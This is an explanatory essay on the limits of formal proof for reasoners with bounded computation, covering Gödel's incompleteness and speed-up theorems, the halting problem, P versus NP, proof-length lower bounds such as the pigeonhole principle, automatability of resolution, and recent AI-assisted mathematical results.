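# The limits of deductive proof for reasoners with bounded computation

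## What a formal proof is and the ways one can be out of reach

A deductive proof leads from premises to a conclusion by steps that never turn true premises into a false conclusion. Logicians have studied which statements have proofs for about a century, and computer scientists have studied how much computation it takes to solve problems since the 1960s. Both subjects apply to reasoners with bounded computation, meaning any person or machine with limited time and memory. Many statements have proofs that no such reasoner could write out or find. A reasoner that must make a decision without a proof has to rely on unverified premises, such as an unproved conjecture, a probability, or trust in its own earlier reasoning. The same difficulty limits what anyone can guarantee about an AI system. How serious the difficulty is depends on why the proof is missing.

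### Formal systems and their proofs

An axiom is a statement accepted without proof. An inference rule lets one derive a new statement from earlier ones. The best-known rule, modus ponens, yields B from "A" and "if A then B". Axioms and rules together make up a formal system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* also requires that a mechanical procedure be able to decide whether a given statement is an axiom and whether a given step applies a rule correctly. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. The last line of a proof is a theorem.

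The standard formal system for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on is Peano arithmetic, or PA. Its language has a symbol for zero, a prime mark for "the next number" (so 0′ is 1 and 0″ is 2), addition and multiplication. Two of its axioms fix the behaviour of addition:

- x + 0 = x
- x + y′ = (x + y)′

These axioms are enough to prove that 1 + 1 = 2. Substituting 0′ for x and 0 for y in the second axiom gives 0′ + 0′ = (0′ + 0)′. Substituting 0′ for x in the first axiom gives 0′ + 0 = 0′. Replacing 0′ + 0 with 0′ in the earlier equation then gives 0′ + 0′ = 0″.

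PA treats multiplication in a similar way and adds the principle of induction: if 0 has some property, and whenever a number has it the next number does too, then every number has it. Induction contributes infinitely many axioms, one for each property the language can express, but a machine can easily tell whether a given line is one of them.

A system is consistent if it proves no contradiction. Consistency is a minimum requirement, since an inconsistent system proves every statement and its theorems therefore carry no information. A system is sound if everything it proves is true, which is a stronger requirement.

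A machine can check a formal proof by going through its lines in order and comparing each one with the axioms and the lines above it. This requires no insight into the subject, and the work grows only as a small power of the proof's length. A machine can therefore also list the theorems of a system, eventually reaching every one. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, a book on the design of AI systems, describes a simple method in which the machine encodes proofs as natural numbers, goes through the numbers from 0 upwards, tests whether each one encodes a valid proof, and prints the last line of each valid proof it finds.

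If a statement has no proof, the listing machine keeps running, and someone watching it never learns whether to keep waiting. The machine therefore can't be used to tell whether a statement is a theorem. In *Gödel's Proof*, the philosopher Suber warns against confusing proofs with theorems, since arithmetic has a mechanical test for being a proof but usually none for being a theorem. The list is also of little practical help for statements that do have proofs. An alphabet of 30 symbols gives about 5×10^147 strings of 100 symbols, and a proof of 100 symbols is very short.

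### Incompleteness and the halting problem

In 1931 Kurt Gödel published two theorems about every formal system that is consistent and can carry out a modest amount of arithmetic. By the first, in the slightly stronger form that J. Barkley Rosser gave it in 1936, the language of any such system contains a statement that the system can neither prove nor disprove. By the second, no such system can prove its own consistency. (The second theorem needs a little more arithmetic than the first.)

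Gödel encoded statements and proofs as numbers, so that "x is a proof of y" became a relation between numbers that the system can calculate. He then constructed a statement G that the system proves equivalent to "G has no proof in the system". If the system proved G, it could verify that proof by calculation, prove that G has a proof, and so derive the negation of G, which is a contradiction. A consistent system therefore has no proof of G, and G is true. The system can carry out this argument, so it proves "if this system is consistent, then G". A consistent system therefore cannot prove its own consistency, since it would then also prove G.

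As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the first theorem concerns proof in one particular system, and whatever one system leaves open another can prove, if only by taking it as an axiom. The theorem therefore doesn't show that some truths are beyond all proof, though people often read it that way. Goodstein's theorem is a natural example. It says that certain sequences of numbers, which can grow enormously, always eventually reach 0. Reuben Goodstein proved it in 1944 by methods that go beyond PA, and in 1982 Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that PA cannot prove it. Gerhard Gentzen also proved PA's consistency in 1936, using a stronger form of induction that anyone who accepts the proof has to trust.

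The second theorem also shows how consistency and soundness come apart. Add to PA the axiom "PA is inconsistent". If PA is in fact consistent, the enlarged system is consistent as well, because a contradiction in it would amount to a proof in PA of PA's own consistency. Yet the enlarged system proves a falsehood. (Löb's theorem, a relative of the second theorem, limits in a similar way what a system can prove about the truth of its own theorems.)

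Alan Turing found a limit of the same kind for computers, in work published in 1937. The halting problem is to determine whether a given program, run on a given input, will ever stop. No program can do this correctly in every case. Suppose a program H could. Someone could then write a program D that runs H on D itself, loops forever if H outputs "stops", and stops if H outputs "runs forever". H would be wrong about D whichever answer it gave.

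Incompleteness also follows from the undecidability of the halting problem. If, for each program that runs forever, a sound system could prove that it never stops, we could decide whether any given program stops by running it while listing the system's theorems. Eventually, either the program would stop or a proof that it never stops would appear. This procedure would solve the halting problem, so no such system exists.

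### The cost of an answer

For most questions that people put to computers, some procedure is certain to find the answer, but it may take too long. Complexity theorists count the steps a method needs in the worst case and ask how that number grows with n, the length of the input. Polynomial time grows like a fixed power of n, such as n^2, and exponential time grows like 2^n. Time is subexponential if it grows more slowly than 2^(cn) for every positive constant c. An example is 2^√n, which still outgrows every polynomial.

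| n | n^2 | 2^√n | 2^n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 9 | about 1,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | about 1,000 | about 10^30 |
| 300 | 90,000 | about 160,000 | about 2×10^90 |
| 10,000 | 10^8 | about 10^30 | about 2×10^3010 |

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some method solves in polynomial time. Theorists commonly treat these as the feasible problems, those that a real reasoner could solve. Alan Cobham and Jack Edmonds proposed this working convention in 1965, but it fits extreme cases badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* gives the examples of a method that takes 2^1000 × n steps, which is polynomial though nobody could run it, and one that takes 2^(0.000001n) steps, which is exponential but would be fast on any input of ordinary size.

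NP is the class of problems for which every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a machine can check in polynomial time. One example is the problem of whether a large number has a divisor between 2 and some given limit. Finding such a divisor may be very hard, but it serves as a certificate because a single division confirms it. Every problem in P is also in NP, but no one knows whether the two classes are the same.

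The standard example of a problem in NP is 3-SAT. Its input is a list of conditions on variables that can each be true or false, where each condition offers at most three alternatives, and the question is whether some choice of values meets all the conditions at once. Here is a small case with three variables:

- p1 is true, or p2 is true, or p3 is true
- p1 is false, or p2 is true, or p3 is false
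- p1 is true, or p2 is false, or p3 is false

Three variables allow eight combinations of values. Each condition excludes one of them, so five remain, including the one that makes all three variables true. With 300 variables there are 2^300 combinations, far too many to try one by one. 3-SAT matters beyond logic because any problem in NP can be quickly translated into it, so a polynomial method for 3-SAT would put all of NP into P. Some methods are better than trying every combination, but until recently all those with a guarantee took exponential time. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the conjecture that they must. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026, and Aaronson (2026), in *Podcast about the Topic*, mentions the refutation among a run of major problems that AI has solved.

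A "yes" answer to a 3-SAT problem always has a short proof, which is a combination of values that satisfies every condition. A proof of a "no" answer has to rule out every combination, and nobody knows a form of proof for this that is always short.

### A program with 300-bit inputs

Suppose a program Q reads 300 binary digits, runs for at most a million steps, and prints either 0 or 1. Suppose also that someone correctly claims that Q never prints 1.

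PA then proves it, because each run of Q is a finite calculation, and a fragment of PA without induction is enough to prove the result of any finite calculation. PA can therefore prove that Q prints 0 on the input of 300 zeros, then on the next input, and so on to the last. It can also prove that there are no other inputs, so the claim follows. Neither of Gödel's theorems prevents this, and neither does the halting problem, since every run stops.

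But the proof has 2^300 cases, or about 2×10^90. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a 250-digit binary numeral can denote a number larger than the age of the universe in Planck times, a unit of about 5×10^-44 seconds. A machine that had tried one input every Planck time since the Big Bang would not yet have tried every 250-bit input, and each further bit doubles the work. The new methods for 3-SAT do not obviously help, because translating Q into 3-SAT adds variables for the intermediate steps of its computation, so the translated problem has far more than 300 variables.

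Hibbard also separates incompleteness from the computation needed to find proofs. He argues that AI agents can reason about their own actions without infinite sets, because the universe can have only finitely many states. Over a finite domain, one can replace "for every x" with a list of all the cases, so every statement can be proved or disproved and Gödel's theorems do not apply. But he grants that the resulting statements may be too long to work with, and that an agent with limited resources may fail to find proofs that exist.

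Checking every case is one way to prove a claim about a program, but some programs allow a much shorter proof. Suppose that Q treats its input as a whole number x, computes x(x + 1), and prints the last binary digit of the result. A two-line proof shows that Q prints 0 in all 2^300 cases, because either x or x + 1 is even, so their product is even and its last binary digit is 0.

### Four obstacles

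Variants of the example show four different ways in which a proof can be out of reach.

A claim may have no proof in the system at all. Suppose a program R reads a number of any length, tests whether it encodes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA, and prints 1 if it does. The claim that R never prints 1 amounts to the consistency of PA, which PA cannot prove if it is consistent. If R accepts only 300-bit inputs, PA can again settle the claim by going through the cases. A reasoner who needs the unrestricted claim can adopt a stronger system that proves it, but must then trust the stronger axioms.

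In other cases a proof exists, but every proof is too long. Suppose that Q scrambles its 300 bits as a cipher would and prints 1 only if the result matches a fixed pattern. If no input produces the pattern, PA can prove this, but the shortest proof may not be much shorter than checking all 2^300 inputs. The length of the shortest proof depends on the axioms as well as the statement, and by Gödel's speed-up theorem, stronger axioms can shorten some proofs enormously. A reasoner can instead sample inputs. If a million random inputs all give 0, it can reasonably conclude with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about three inputs in a million give 1, but this still allows up to about 6×10^84 exceptions.

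A short proof can also exist but be hard to find. Suppose that a single 300-bit input does make the scrambling program Q print 1. That input and a record of the run then prove the statement "Q prints 1 on some 300-bit input". A computer could check this proof in moments, but finding the input may mean searching through 2^300 candidates. Factoring is an example from ordinary mathematics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions numbers of around 400 decimal digits whose factors nobody knows or is likely to find with present methods, although the factors would fit on a few lines. Until a search like these ends, a reasoner can adopt a conjecture about its outcome and work out what follows, or give the outcome a probability.

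Finally, the missing premise may be about the world. "The computer in this room will never print 1" does not follow from any theorem about Q alone. It also requires that the computer is running Q, that its memory holds what was written there, and that nobody interferes with it. Deduction can use such premises but cannot supply them. Hibbard makes this point about AI agents, whose proofs about their surroundings assume probabilities for what they will observe and for the reliability of their own memory. He concludes that such proofs are no more reliable than statistical calculations. That seems too strong, since a valid proof still rules out mistakes between premises and conclusion, which a loose calculation may not. But the proof does not establish its premises, so a reasoner has to rely on observation for those and state the conclusion as conditional on them.

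## Theorems whose shortest proofs are too long to write

If a program that scrambles its 300 input bits never prints 1, Peano arithmetic (PA) can prove this, but the shortest proof may be too long to write. Nobody knows how to show that a much shorter proof doesn't exist. Logicians can show this for certain other statements, and a stronger system can often prove them in a few pages.

The shortest proofs of some theorems are far longer than any that computers handle today. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with the company's model Claude. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the proof is about 17 million lines long in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and Lean's checker accepted it. In 2017 Marijn Heule announced a two-petabyte proof (about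 2×10^15 bytes) about a problem in combinatorics. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, so nobody will ever write down a proof of 10^100 symbols.

### A sentence about the length of its own proofs

Let n be a very large number with a short name, such as 10^100. The method Gödel used to construct his sentence G can also produce a sentence S that PA proves equivalent to "S has no PA proof shorter than n symbols".

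Suppose S had a PA proof shorter than n symbols. As with G, PA could verify that proof by calculation and so prove the negation of S as well. If PA is consistent, then, S has no proof that short. This is what S states, so S is true.

S also has a proof in PA. Only finitely many strings have fewer than n symbols, and none of them is a proof of S. PA can verify this for each string by calculation, and together these calculations prove S. The same method fails for G, because G rules out proofs of every length and no finite list of checks covers them all. With an alphabet of 30 symbols, this proof of S checks about 30^n strings. PA may have a shorter proof, but since S is true, every proof of it has at least n symbols.

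If we add the axiom "PA is consistent" to PA, the enlarged system can prove S, because the argument that S is true used only this axiom and facts that PA can prove. The proof is short, and its length hardly depends on n, which appears in it only as an expression such as 10^100. Replacing 10^100 with 10^(10^100) adds a few symbols to the proof. In PA alone, the same change raises the minimum length from 10^100 symbols to 10^(10^100).

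### Gödel's speed-up theorem

Gödel published a general result of this kind, his speed-up theorem, in 1936. It concerns a series of systems that starts with PA, whose variables stand for numbers. Second-order arithmetic adds variables for sets of numbers, third-order arithmetic adds variables for sets of those sets, and so on. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, each system has infinitely many theorems whose shortest proof in that system is longer than f(l), where l is the length of the theorem's shortest proof in the next system up.

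Buss (2021) points out in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs* that Gödel stated his speed-up theorem for length measured in lines and never supplied a proof. Andrzej Mostowski proved the version that counts symbols in 1952. The version that counts lines took longer to prove because a single line can be enormous. In 1994 Buss proved a strong form of the line version, in which the higher system proves every statement in some infinite family within a fixed number of lines, while no fixed number is enough for the lower system.

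In 1971, Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski published an argument showing that the choice of added axiom matters little. Pudlák's handbook chapter *The Lengths of Proofs* (1998) presents it in a few lines. Let A be any statement that PA cannot prove. Suppose some computable function f limited how much longer a theorem's shortest proof in PA could be than its shortest proof in PA plus A.

Suppose Peano arithmetic (PA) does not prove a statement A, and some computable function f bounds the length of a theorem's shortest proof in PA, given the length of its shortest proof in PA plus A. For any statement B, PA plus A proves "A or B" almost at once, because A is an axiom. If PA alone also proves "A or B", it has a proof no longer than f allows, so a program could determine whether PA proves it by checking every string up to that length. But PA proves "A or B" exactly when PA plus the negation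 of A proves B. The program would therefore decide which statements are theorems of PA plus the negation of A. No program can do this for a consistent system that contains arithmetic, so f cannot exist.

### Finite consistency statements

Finite consistency statements are more useful examples than the sentence S, which is of little interest apart from its length. For each number n, let Con(n) be the statement that no PA proof of a contradiction has at most n symbols. If PA is consistent, each Con(n) is true, and PA can prove it by checking all strings of at most n symbols. The number of these strings grows exponentially with n.

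Pudlák showed in 1986 that PA has a much shorter proof of Con(n), whose length in symbols is at most a fixed power of n. PA cannot define truth for all of its own statements, but it can define truth for statements up to any given level of complexity. A proof of n symbols contains only statements of limited complexity. PA can therefore prove that the axioms within the limit are true, that each rule preserves truth, and that 0 = 1 is false, so it follows that no proof of that size ends in 0 = 1. This argument covers all the candidate proofs together, so its length does not grow exponentially with n.

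Harvey Friedman showed in 1979 that, for some fixed ε greater than 0, every PA proof of Con(n) has more than n^ε symbols. Buss sketches the argument, which uses a sentence like S with a small power of n as its bound. If that sentence were false, PA would have a short proof of it and also, by checking that proof, a fairly short proof of its negation. Together, these would give a proof of a contradiction with at most n symbols. This argument can be formalized in PA, so a proof of Con(n) can be extended to a proof of the sentence with relatively few extra symbols. A very short proof of Con(n) would then give a proof of the sentence that is too short to exist. For one formulation of the logic, Pudlák later raised this lower limit to about n/(log n)^2. When n is 10^100, this is roughly 10^95 symbols, up to a constant factor.

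In PA plus "PA is consistent", the finite consistency statement for n = 10^100 is just an instance of the new axiom. Proving it only requires substituting the numeral for n, which has 333 digits in binary. *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016) uses this idea to give a roundabout proof of Gödel's second theorem. If a system could prove its own consistency, it would have proofs of its finite consistency statements about as long as the numeral for n, and Friedman's limit rules out proofs that short.

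Both S and Con(n) are statements about proofs, and Pudlák conceded in 1998 that lower bounds on proof length were available only for artificial statements or for natural statements in very weak systems. Friedman's work on finite trees comes closest to an exception. One of his theorems is that, for some n, any sequence of n rooted trees in which the kth tree has at most k + 10 vertices contains a tree that fits inside a later one. This theorem has a short proof in second-order arithmetic, and it can also be proved in PA, but every PA proof has at least as many symbols as the value of an exponential tower of a thousand 2s.

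### Boolos's curious inference

In 1987 the logician George Boolos gave an example that involves no coding of proofs. It has five premises about a function F and a property D, where x + 1 means "the next thing after x":

- F(x, 1) = 2
- F(1, y + 1) = F(1, y) + 2
- F(x + 1, y + 1) = F(x, F(x + 1, y))
- 1 has the property D
- if x has D, then x + 1 has D

The conclusion is that F(5, 5) has property D. On the ordinary numbers, F(1, y) is 2y, F(2, y) is 2^y, and F(3, y) is an exponential tower of y 2s. F(4, 4) is a tower of 65,536 2s, and F(5, 5) is far larger.

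The conclusion follows in first-order logic, whose variables stand only for individual things. The obvious derivation starts from 1 and applies the last premise repeatedly until it reaches F(5, 5). Boolos showed that no first-order derivation is short enough to write. The philosopher Jeffrey Ketland explains that a derivation has to reduce F(5, 5) to a numeral, which makes its length at least 2^2^...^2, an exponential stack of 65,536 2s.

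Second-order logic also has variables for sets, and under its comprehension principle every expressible property determines a set. We can therefore define N as the set of things that belong to every set that contains 1 and also contains x + 1 whenever it contains x. By induction, F(x, y) is in N whenever x and y are. Since 5 is in N, so is F(5, 5). The last two premises imply that everything in N has D, including F(5, 5). The full proof takes a page or two. In *Boolos Curious Inference*, Ketland divides it into fourteen lemmas, each of which the proof assistant Isabelle verifies quickly. Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2025) then got automated provers to find a short proof after people had suggested one or two suitable definitions.

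### Pigeons and holes

Proofs can also be too long in propositional logic, which has only true/false variables and connectives such as "and", "or" and "not". Resolution is the most widely studied proof system for it. Each line of a resolution proof is a clause, a list of alternatives of which at least one must hold. The only rule derives "A or B" from "A or x" and "B or not x". A proof refutes a set of clauses by deriving the empty clause, which lists no alternatives and so cannot be true.

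Suppose two pigeons are both in a hole that has room for one. The clauses are "pigeon 1 is in the hole", "pigeon 2 is in the hole", and "pigeon 1 is not in the hole or pigeon 2 is not in the hole". Combining the first and third clauses gives "pigeon 2 is not in the hole". Combining that with the second clause gives the empty clause.

If n + 1 pigeons are placed in n holes, at least two must share a hole. This is the pigeonhole principle, and in 1985 Armin Haken proved that the number of lines in the shortest resolution refutation of its negation grows exponentially with n. Many practical programs for 3-SAT in effect build a resolution refutation as they run, so they cannot be fast on these inputs.

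In *An exponential lower bound for the bit pigeonhole principle*, Braun (2026) wrote each pigeon's hole as a binary label of ℓ digits, which gives n = 2^ℓ holes. He proved that for ℓ of 32 or more, a refutation needs more than e^(n/(32768ℓ^2)) lines. With 32 digits there are about 4.3 billion holes, and the bound is e^128, or about 4×10^55 lines. Stating the problem already takes about 4×10^28 clauses, so nobody would meet this case in practice. Braun did not try to find the best constants. But doubling the number of holes multiplies the clauses by eight and raises the bound to about 3×10^104 lines.

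Braun's bound holds for resolution over parities, a system that extends resolution with reasoning about whether a sum of variables is even or odd. A year earlier, *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Size of ResLin Proofs* (2025) still described a superpolynomial bound for this system as a challenge. Braun worked with substantial help from Claude and GPT models and checked the main results in Lean.

In 1976, Stephen Cook showed that resolution has short proofs of the pigeonhole principle if it may introduce new variables as abbreviations. The proof starts by assuming that n + 1 pigeons sit in n holes without sharing. It then removes one pigeon and one hole, and if another pigeon was in the removed hole, that pigeon moves to the hole the removed pigeon left. Now n pigeons sit in n − 1 holes without sharing. New variables describe this arrangement, and the step repeats until two pigeons must sit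 in one hole without sharing, which is impossible. The number of lines grows polynomially with n.

### Is there a system with short proofs of everything?

In 1979 Cook and Robert Reckhow asked whether some propositional system has short proofs of every tautology (a formula that is true for all values of its variables). They allowed any form of proof that a machine can check in polynomial time. *The Proof Analysis Problem for Constant-Depth Frege* (2026) defines a system as polynomially bounded if, for some constant c, every tautology of length m has a proof of length at most m^c.

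Cook and Reckhow proved that a polynomially bounded proof system, one in which every tautology has a proof of length polynomial in its own, exists if and only if NP = coNP. The class coNP contains the problems whose "no" answers have short certificates. Deciding whether a formula is a tautology is one of these problems, since values that make the formula false certify a "no", and it is among the hardest in the class. In a polynomially bounded system, proofs would be short certificates for "yes" answers as well, which would put all of coNP into NP. Conversely, if NP = coNP, such certificates would exist and could serve as proofs. Most complexity theorists expect the two classes to differ. Proving this would also show that P and NP differ, since P = NP would make all three classes the same.

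Refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis would not settle whether every unsatisfiable 3-SAT formula has a polynomial-length proof of unsatisfiability. Under Cook and Reckhow's definition, the record of a deterministic 3-SAT algorithm's run on an unsatisfiable formula counts as a proof, so a subexponential-time algorithm would give subexponential-length proofs. These could still be longer than any polynomial. Resolution could not efficiently simulate such an algorithm, because some unsatisfiable 3-SAT formulas provably require exponentially long resolution proofs.

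Researchers have therefore tried to prove lower bounds on proof length for one system after another. An important target is Frege systems, which are textbook propositional logic with arbitrary formulas as lines. Researchers have proved exponential lower bounds for bounded-depth Frege systems, which limit how deeply "and" and "or" may alternate. Some of the hard statements are ordinary. *Associativity of Multiplication Is Hard for Resolution* (2026) shows that neither resolution nor bounded-depth Frege has short proofs that (a × b) × c = a × (b × c) for numbers with a given number of digits. Peano arithmetic proves the law for all numbers by a short induction.

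The next step is to prove lower bounds for proofs whose bounded-depth formulas can also count modulo a prime, for instance to test whether a sum is even. This problem has been open since the late 1980s. *A Degree–Size Relation for Resolution over Polynomials* (2026), another AI-assisted paper, shows that strong enough lower bounds on the degree of certain algebraic proofs would settle it. Conneryd (2026), in *Random (log n)-CNF Formulas Are Hard for Depth-2 Frege with Modular Gates*, proved the required bound for formulas of depth 2, using proofs conceived mainly by ChatGPT models. He also showed that this approach can't give the stronger bounds needed for greater depths if it uses his random formulas.

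| System | What a line may contain | Known lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | alternatives, each a variable or its negation | exponential |
| Bounded-depth Frege | formulas of limited depth | exponential |
| Resolution over parities | alternatives about even and odd sums | exponential (Braun) |
| Bounded-depth Frege with counting modulo a prime | formulas of limited depth that can count | superpolynomial at depth 2 (Conneryd), open beyond that |
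| Frege | any formula | none superpolynomial |
| Extended Frege | any formula, with abbreviations | none superpolynomial |

*Proof Complexity of Linear Logics* (2026) reports that all known techniques for proving lower bounds on proof length fail for unrestricted Frege systems. Alekseev (2026), in *A Lower Bound for Polynomial Calculus with Extension Rule*, proves an exponential lower bound for an algebraic system that can simulate Extended Frege. However, the bound is for an equation with very large coefficients and doesn't carry over to propositional formulas in Frege systems.

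Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that on 23 November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published separate proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Joshua Grochow and Toniann Pitassi had shown that superpolynomial lower bounds for a strong algebraic proof system would imply VP ≠ VNP. The implication runs only in that direction, so the new theorem gives no lower bound on proofs, but it removes one reason to think such bounds were out of reach.

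### Shorter proofs as a reason to adopt an axiom

Anyone who relies on PA's theorems already assumes that PA is consistent, so adopting "PA is consistent" as an axiom adds little risk. It also replaces a proof of perhaps 10^95 symbols with one that fits in a book. A reasoner with unlimited time could learn that Con(10^100) is true without the axiom, but a bounded reasoner needs it or another assumption that serves the same purpose. Shortening a proof is therefore a reason to adopt an axiom even when the weaker system could, in principle, prove the theorem without it.

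Pudlák finds it awkward for the study of proof lengths that a new axiom can make a proof much shorter. Suppose someone showed, after great effort, that P ≠ NP has no feasible proof in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), the standard foundation for mathematics. Adding the axiom "ZF is consistent", which most mathematicians would accept, might still allow a short proof.

Shorter proofs are not evidence that an axiom is true. Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski's argument shows that any axiom PA cannot prove will shorten the proofs of some of PA's theorems by as much as one likes. "PA is inconsistent" is such an axiom, and it is false if PA is consistent. Using this axiom does no harm when the statement it helps to prove is also a theorem of PA. But a reasoner that has only the short proof usually can't tell whether PA also proves the statement, so it needs another reason to trust the axiom.

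Some extensions avoid this difficulty. Cook's new variables are only abbreviations. Gödel–Bernays set theory adds classes to ZF but proves exactly the same statements about sets, so anyone who trusts ZF can trust it on those statements. Its proofs can still be much shorter. Let n be the value of an exponential tower of k 2s. Gödel–Bernays set theory can prove that ZF has no proof of a contradiction with at most n symbols, and the length of this proof grows roughly as k^2. Any proof of the same statement in ZF has length at least a fixed power of n.

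Without such a guarantee, one might try to prove in the weaker system that the stronger one at least has no short contradictions. This proof may also be too long to write. According to *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017), Pudlák conjectured that a system T has no polynomial-length proofs of the finite consistency statements for T plus "T is consistent". *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) considers a similar conjecture about a sceptic who doubts PA and accepts only some much weaker system. If that conjecture is right, any proof the sceptic accepts would rule out only contradictions much shorter than the proof itself, so the sceptic could reasonably keep looking for longer contradictions.

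## Why short proofs can still be hard to find

Some theorems may have proofs short enough to fit in a book, yet nobody knows how to find them. In a March 1956 letter to the mathematician John von Neumann, Kurt Gödel asked how hard such searches have to be. The letter came to light only around 1989. Urquhart (2014) points out in *Von Neumann, Gödel and Complexity Theory* that the letter can be read as the first formulation of the P versus NP problem, which computer scientists did not pose until 1971.

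### Gödel's bounded question

Gödel (1956), in *The Gödel Letter*, described a machine that takes a formula F of first-order logic and a number n, and decides whether F has a proof of n symbols. Such a machine is easy to build, because it can test every string of that length. Gödel wanted to know how fast it could be. Let φ(n) be the most steps the machine needs for any formula. He noted that φ(n) must grow at least in proportion to n, and thought it quite possible that it grows no faster than n or n^2 for the best machine.

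A mathematician could then choose n so large that a longer proof would be of no use, and run the machine on a conjecture and on its negation. With n = 10^9, a proof could fill about a thousand books. If the number of steps φ(n) were n^2, each run would need 10^18 steps, which the fastest supercomputers can do in about a second. The mathematician would learn that the conjecture has a proof, that it has a disproof, or that neither fits into a thousand books. Gödel concluded that such a machine could completely replace a mathematician's thinking about yes-or-no questions.

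Turing's undecidability result does not rule out a procedure for deciding whether a statement has a proof of length at most n, because there are only finitely many strings of that length to test. In *Gödel's lost letter*, Yodaiken (2009) sees the letter as correcting the simplistic way computer scientists often present Turing's proof.

### Why the question is NP-complete

A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and a machine can quickly translate every other problem in NP into it. Gödel's question, put as "does F have a proof of at most n symbols?", is NP-complete when we measure running time against n rather than the number of digits in n. It is in NP because the proof is a certificate that a machine can check quickly.

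To show that every other problem in NP translates into it, it is enough to translate 3-SAT. Take a list of 3-SAT conditions on the variables p1 to pk. Let P be a property, let a and b be names, and consider this sentence:

- If a has P and b lacks P, then there are things x1, ..., xk that meet all the conditions, reading "pi is true" as "xi has P".

If some choice of values meets the conditions, we can prove the sentence by replacing each true variable with a and each false variable with b, then checking the conditions one at a time. In the earlier example with three variables, making all three true works, so the proof replaces all three variables with a and checks three conditions. The length of such a proof is at most a fixed polynomial in the length of the list.

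If no choice of values meets the conditions, the sentence is false whenever a has P and b lacks it. First-order logic is sound, so in that case the sentence has no proof of any length. Therefore, if we set n to the polynomial limit, the answer to Gödel's question about the sentence is "yes" exactly when the 3-SAT problem has a solution.

It follows that a polynomial method for Gödel's question exists if and only if P = NP. Such a method would also let us find the proofs. Deciding whether some proof of at most n symbols begins with a given string is also a problem in NP, so we could do it in polynomial time and use the answers to build a proof one symbol at a time. With an alphabet of 30 symbols, this takes at most 30 questions per symbol.

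Most complexity theorists expect that P ≠ NP and that no such method exists, but they are far from proving it. Chukhin (2026), in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*, describes the gap in terms of circuits, which are networks of simple logical gates. A program that runs for T steps translates into a circuit with at most about T log T gates, so showing that some problem in NP needs circuits larger than any polynomial would separate P from NP. Nobody has yet shown that any problem in NP needs circuits whose size grows faster than linearly with the input. Theorists are therefore confident that P ≠ NP largely because attempts to find fast methods have failed, and such failures can mislead.

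### The cost of trying every proof

A blind search for a proof of l bits may have to test all 2^(l+1) − 2 non-empty strings of at most l bits. A proof written in a 30-symbol alphabet takes about 4.9 bits per symbol. The table gives the search time for a machine that tests 10^18 strings per second.

| Length in bits | Length in symbols | Time to test every string |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 12 | 2 seconds |
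| 80 | 16 | 4 weeks |
| 100 | 20 | 80,000 years |
| 200 | 41 | 10^35 years |

A search that considers only valid steps does much better, though its running time still grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Suppose a theorem has one proof, which takes 50 steps, and there are ten valid choices at each step. A blind search then has 10^50 possible sequences to try. A guide that picks the right step half the time needs about 10^15 attempts on average, and one that is right nine times in ten needs only about 190. The example is simplified, since real searches can back up from a dead end and most theorems have more than one proof, but it shows how much a search can gain from better guesses. Such guesses may come from experience with similar problems, but a worst-case guarantee would require guesses that are good for every formula.

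### Automatability

Gödel's question is hard, but a more modest kind of search might still succeed. No search can be fast on a statement whose shortest proof is very long, such as the pigeonhole principle in resolution, so it seems fairer to judge a search's speed relative to the length of the shortest proof. A proof system is automatable if some program, given any statement provable in the system, finds a proof in time polynomial in the combined length of the statement and its shortest proof.

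Automating resolution means writing a program that finds a refutation quickly whenever a short one exists. The program could still take exponential time on the pigeonhole formulas, which have no short resolution refutations. Atserias and Müller proved in *Automating Resolution is NP-Hard* (2019) that no such program exists unless P = NP.

Atserias and Müller translate any 3-SAT problem F into a set of clauses G. Roughly, G encodes the claim that F has a resolution refutation of a certain length. If some values satisfy F, then G has a short refutation. Resolution preserves truth, so every line of the supposed refutation of F would hold for those values, but its last line is the empty clause, which never holds. Atserias and Müller also show that if F is unsatisfiable, every refutation of G has at least exponential length. We could therefore use a program that automated resolution to solve 3-SAT,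 by running it on G for a suitable polynomial number of steps and checking whether it finds a refutation.

The theorem assumes only that P ≠ NP. Michael Alekhnovich and Alexander Razborov had earlier reached the same conclusion from a stronger assumption. No weaker assumption would be enough, because if P = NP, a program could find short proofs symbol by symbol in any system whose proofs a machine can check in polynomial time.

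This is a worst-case result. It implies that for every program, some formulas have short refutations that the program fails to find in polynomial time, but it doesn't show how common these formulas are or whether anyone would want to refute them. Engineers regularly run resolution-based programs on formulas with millions of variables that describe chips and software, and often get an answer quickly.

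### Four thousand open problems

AI models have provided a large body of evidence about how hard it is to find proofs in practice. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt, which told the model to produce a full solution even if the problem was "open".

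*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63 per cent of the 372 families as fully solved and another 27 per cent as solved in special cases. If each family stands for one problem, the model made progress on about 9 per cent of the problems and fully solved about 6 per cent. Counterexamples make up 21 per cent of the results, and most of the rest are general proofs, so the model did not succeed mainly by searching for a single object that refutes a conjecture.

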